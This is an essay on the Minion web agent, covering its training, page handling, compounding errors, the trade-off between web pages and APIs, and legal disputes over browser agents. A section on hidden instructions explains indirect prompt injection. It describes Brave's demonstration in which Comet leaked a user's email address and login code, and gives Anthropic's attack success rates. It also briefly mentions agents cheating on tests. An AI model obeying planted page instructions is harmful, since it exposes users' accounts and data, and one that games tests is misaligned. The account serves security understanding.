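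Early versions of Minion also made things up, and kept entering "John Doe" instead of asking for the user's name. The team found it could prevent this by listing the name as "undefined" in the prompt. It could then fine-tune on examples where the chat contained the name and the model used it, and others where the name was missing and the model asked for it. A separate check looked for values the model could not have derived from its context. Graveley says that after enough cases like this the model starts to generalise, for instance to addresses and phone numbers. But he never considered form-filling solved, and when something broke, the team added a test for it.

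### Getting the page into the model

A page on a large site like Amazon could be half a megabyte. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 125,000 tokens, while Code Interpreter's context window held about 8,000 in July 2023.

The team's first solution was to extract the buttons and entry fields and have the model rank them. Even these didn't all fit, so the model chose from 10 or 20 at a time. A page with 200 controls, split into batches of 20, would take ten calls and then an eleventh to choose among the winners. Graveley disliked this because a control means little out of context. On a page of hotels with a "Select" button beside each, the model needs to see which hotel each button belongs to. Chroma's interviewer, Anton, added that a model's preferences may be inconsistent. It might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the result would depend on how the software formed the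 batches.

OpenAI then released models with longer context windows. The team compressed the page's HTML (the code that defines its contents) until the whole page fitted, which worked much better. The team also learned which parts of a page mattered. With enough of this data, Minion could pick out the important parts of a full page and send only those to the model that chose the action. Graveley compares the long-context stage to the scaffolding that holds up an arch until the keystone is in. By July 2024 he said the length of the window no longer mattered to Minion.

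### The training data

Graveley guessed that Minion had about 140,000 training samples and used 30,000 of them. He described this as a refining process, and both numbers kept changing.

The way people produced the samples changed as the model improved. At first the model suggested actions until a human labeller approved one. Later the labeller could also say what was wrong, and the model used that hint to try again. Eventually the labeller did the task, and the model supplied the reasoning for each action afterwards. This reasoning may not match the labeller's, but it can still be useful if it leads the model to the same action in similar cases.

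Reviewers then marked bad samples and sent them back with advice. The team also trained models to review samples and calibrated them against the human reviewers. It graded single steps and whole trajectories separately. Both grades are necessary because an agent can loop between two pages while taking steps that are individually reasonable, or book the right hotel after a wrong step.

For some tasks, the team used a second model to play the customer. The team had first given labellers full descriptions of what the customer wanted, but real people seldom know all that in advance. So the simulated customer had the details and answered questions as they came up. Graveley still thought models behaved too sensibly to be realistic customers. He said people mostly publish text that makes sense, but "humans don't always make sense". He wanted to add a customer who kept changing their mind.

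To save money, Minion used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that stores a small set of changes to a model instead of a complete new copy. Graveley said the results were not as good, but a small company could train faster and more cheaply this way. He still thought human labelling was worth paying for because the quality was so high.

### Why small errors matter

Graveley has strong opinions about keeping agents simple, partly because errors accumulate. If each call in a pipeline is right "maybe 90% of the time", he said, "by the end, you've got slop". For a booking that takes ten steps, all of which have to be right, the chance of success is

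0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Now suppose the agent catches and fixes 80% of its errors. Each step then comes out right 98% of the time, and the booking succeeds much more often:

0.90 + (0.10 × 0.80) = 0.98

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

So an agent that makes as many mistakes can complete more than twice as many tasks if it catches most of those mistakes. But if its checking also spoils 5% of the steps that were already right, the success rate falls to 93.5% for each step and about 51% for the booking.

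Minion had some chance of recovering from a mistake because it reread the page before every action. If it entered the wrong city, for example, the results page would show hotels in that city. A non-refundable rate picked by mistake would be harder for it to detect, but the pause before payment gave the user a chance to catch it. The pause is worth having even if it doesn't raise the success rate, because an unwanted non-refundable room may cost hundreds of dollars, while a failed booking wastes a few minutes.

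Graveley's 90% was an illustration, and he gave no success rate for Minion. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If an agent got every step right on nine sites out of ten and every step wrong on the tenth, its steps would be 90% accurate on average, but 90% of its bookings would succeed. Real agents presumably fall somewhere between independent errors and errors confined to certain sites. Rereading the page might not help on the tenth site, and the developers would need better training data.

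### Web pages or APIs

Graveley said that most of what people called agents in 2024 worked through APIs, the commands that companies provide for other software to use. He thought APIs left gaps. A hotel's API might let software search for and book rooms but not request a late check-out, even though the website has a box for it. Somebody then has to discover the gap and write more code to fill it. "If you can do it, it's on the web, more or less," he said. He also liked the web because it usually offers another way to get the same result, so an agent that can't find a restaurant's opening hours in the obvious place can look elsewhere.

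Graveley called the idea that "the web generalizes" a hunch. His evidence for it was that training Minion on Amazon improved its performance on Etsy, eBay, Shopify and Flipkart, though it had no data from those sites. This is encouraging, but he gave no figures, and online shops are more alike than most websites are. Nearly all have a search box, a basket and a checkout. An agent that has learned to use these on Amazon may be no better at finding the right form on a lawyer's website, which was another of his examples.

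His own point about compounding error is a good argument for APIs. If each step is right 98% of the time, a booking that takes three API calls succeeds about 94% of the time, while one that takes 30 browser actions succeeds about 55% of the time. An API can also reject a request that lacks a date, while a web form may fill in tonight's date without warning. Song and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated websites in *Beyond Browsing* (2024). Agents that called APIs did better than agents that browsed, and agents that could do both did best. Models have improved a lot since then, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the case for letting agents do both still holds.

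Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, uses both. The Verge's *Perplexity CEO on why the browser is AI's killer app* presents it as Srinivas's bet that more useful AI will be built in the browser. At its launch in 2025, Comet was already doing the kind of errand Graveley had in mind, judging by the title of Nicoud's *When my browser booked dinner and emailed my husband*. It also supports MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data, according to MIT's AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents and their documented features. A browser agent can therefore use a direct connection where one exists and otherwise click through the website.

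Graveley's argument leaves out whether a website's owner will allow an agent to use the site. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that it had repeatedly asked the company to stop letting its agents buy products for customers. The Verge (2026) reports that federal judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity in March 2026 to stop the agents in its Comet browser from placing Amazon orders for users. She wrote that Amazon had "provided strong evidence" that the browser accessed customers' accounts "without authorization". On this reasoning, it was not enough that the customers had asked for the purchases.

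A shop may also struggle to tell that an agent is visiting. The AI Agent Index found no sign that Comet identifies itself to websites, and Comet's requests appear to come from the user's home internet address. With an API, the shop decides who gets access and can withdraw it, so it's clear whether an agent has permission. But that doesn't help a user whose favourite shop refuses to offer an API.

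Graveley's case therefore holds up best for small sites. A restaurant or a lawyer is unlikely to build an API for agents and has little reason to turn away a customer who sends an agent. His case is weaker for Amazon, where he got his most encouraging results.

### Mistakes on a live website

In his 2023 essay, swyx warned about live-browser agents such as Minion after discussing Voyager, an Nvidia agent that learned to play Minecraft by writing code. Latent Space points out that the real world is less predictable than Minecraft, less well documented and much slower to give feedback. A programmer can test code on a copy of a project, but Minion had no copy of Expedia to practise a customer's booking on. Its pause before payment dealt with the most obvious danger, but an agent can do harm without paying for anything, for example by sending a message to the wrong person.

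The essay also predicted a market for cloud services in which agents could run code safely. Perplexity's later agent, Computer, runs in the cloud. Srinivas told Fortune (2026) that this made it safer than OpenClaw, which typically runs on the user's machine with broad access to files and passwords. He compared that approach to malware. He was promoting a competing product, but his basic point is sound, because an agent in a locked-down environment can't delete files it can't reach. However, an agent with access to a user's shopping account can place the wrong order just as easily from the cloud.

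### Hidden instructions

Swyx was writing about the agent's own mistakes, but someone else can also cause them deliberately. Minion's model read the page and the chat together, as most web agents do. Suppose a hotel page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to open the user's email and forward the latest message. A person won't see the instruction, but the model will read it and may follow it as though it came from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

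In August 2025 Brave, which makes a rival browser, demonstrated such an attack on Comet. Its researchers hid instructions in a comment on Reddit and asked Comet to summarise the page. The agent looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted both as a reply to the comment. Graveley's pause before payment would not have prevented this, because no step involved a payment.

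That month Anthropic published test results for its own browser agent, Claude for Chrome. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% with them. The protections included asking the user before risky actions, limiting which sites the agent could visit and scanning for suspicious instructions. In November 2025 the company reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model with better safeguards, against an attacker that adapted its methods. The tests differed, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly. Anthropic said that 1% was still a meaningful risk, and an attacker who plants a comment on a popular page may reach thousands of agents.

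Selecting only the relevant parts of a page, as Minion did, might remove some hidden text by luck, but it isn't reliable, because an agent choosing a hotel should read the reviews and anyone can write one. The AI Agent Index notes that Comet shows users a record of its actions and lets them stop it. Those features help a user who is watching, but much of an agent's appeal is that the user can do something else while it works.

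### Graveley's view of AI risk

According to Buteau, Graveley said in his No Priors interview that he was more immediately worried about malicious people using AI than about AI itself killing humanity, though he appreciated that others studied the latter. He endorsed testing society's defences, including better detection of automated impersonation and spam. No Priors confirms in its episode notes that the conversation covered "stress testing society's resilience", but the notes don't mention the comparison between the two risks. That comparison rests on Buteau's paraphrase, so its exact emphasis is uncertain.

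His view was reasonable as a claim about what was more urgent in March 2023. Someone could agree with it and still think the worse outcome is quite likely in the long run. Prompt injection fits his concern well, because a malicious person is using somebody else's AI. The agents that cheat on their tests fit neither of his categories, since nobody told them to cheat and the damage is usually small. His wish for better detection of automated impersonation is also in some tension with web agents that look like ordinary customers to a site.

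### After Minion

Minion's fate is unclear. E2B's *Minion AI*, an undated entry in a directory of agents, lists the product as being at the waitlist stage. In July 2024, Graveley was still describing it as an operating business. Buteau, citing Graveley's résumé, says Graveley later worked on Perplexity's Comet, but doesn't say when or in what role. If so, he took his experience with web agents to a company whose chief executive had been on the same Latent Space call. This doesn't show that Perplexity bought Minion or used its technology.

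Buteau also summarises "Omniscient Agents", a later essay by Graveley about software development. Graveley argues that human attention becomes the bottleneck as agents take on larger goals, so agents should know more about the business they work for while still coordinating with one another. This is quite a change from 2023, when by Buteau's account he told No Priors that he found it hard to imagine agents writing almost all code.

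The proposal should let agents ask fewer questions, because they would know why a company wants a feature, but it also gives each agent more private information to leak if someone hijacks it and more text to sort through. Graveley seems to have given agents less context in his own work. Buteau cites an account by Tenzin Wangdhen, who worked with him, in which Graveley kept prompts short for familiar tasks and saved the context for whatever was unusual about the project. He also limited the work to a short, fixed list of tasks, each with a result someone could check. Before that, Wangdhen had found that running more agents at once without clear direction mostly produced more unfinished work.
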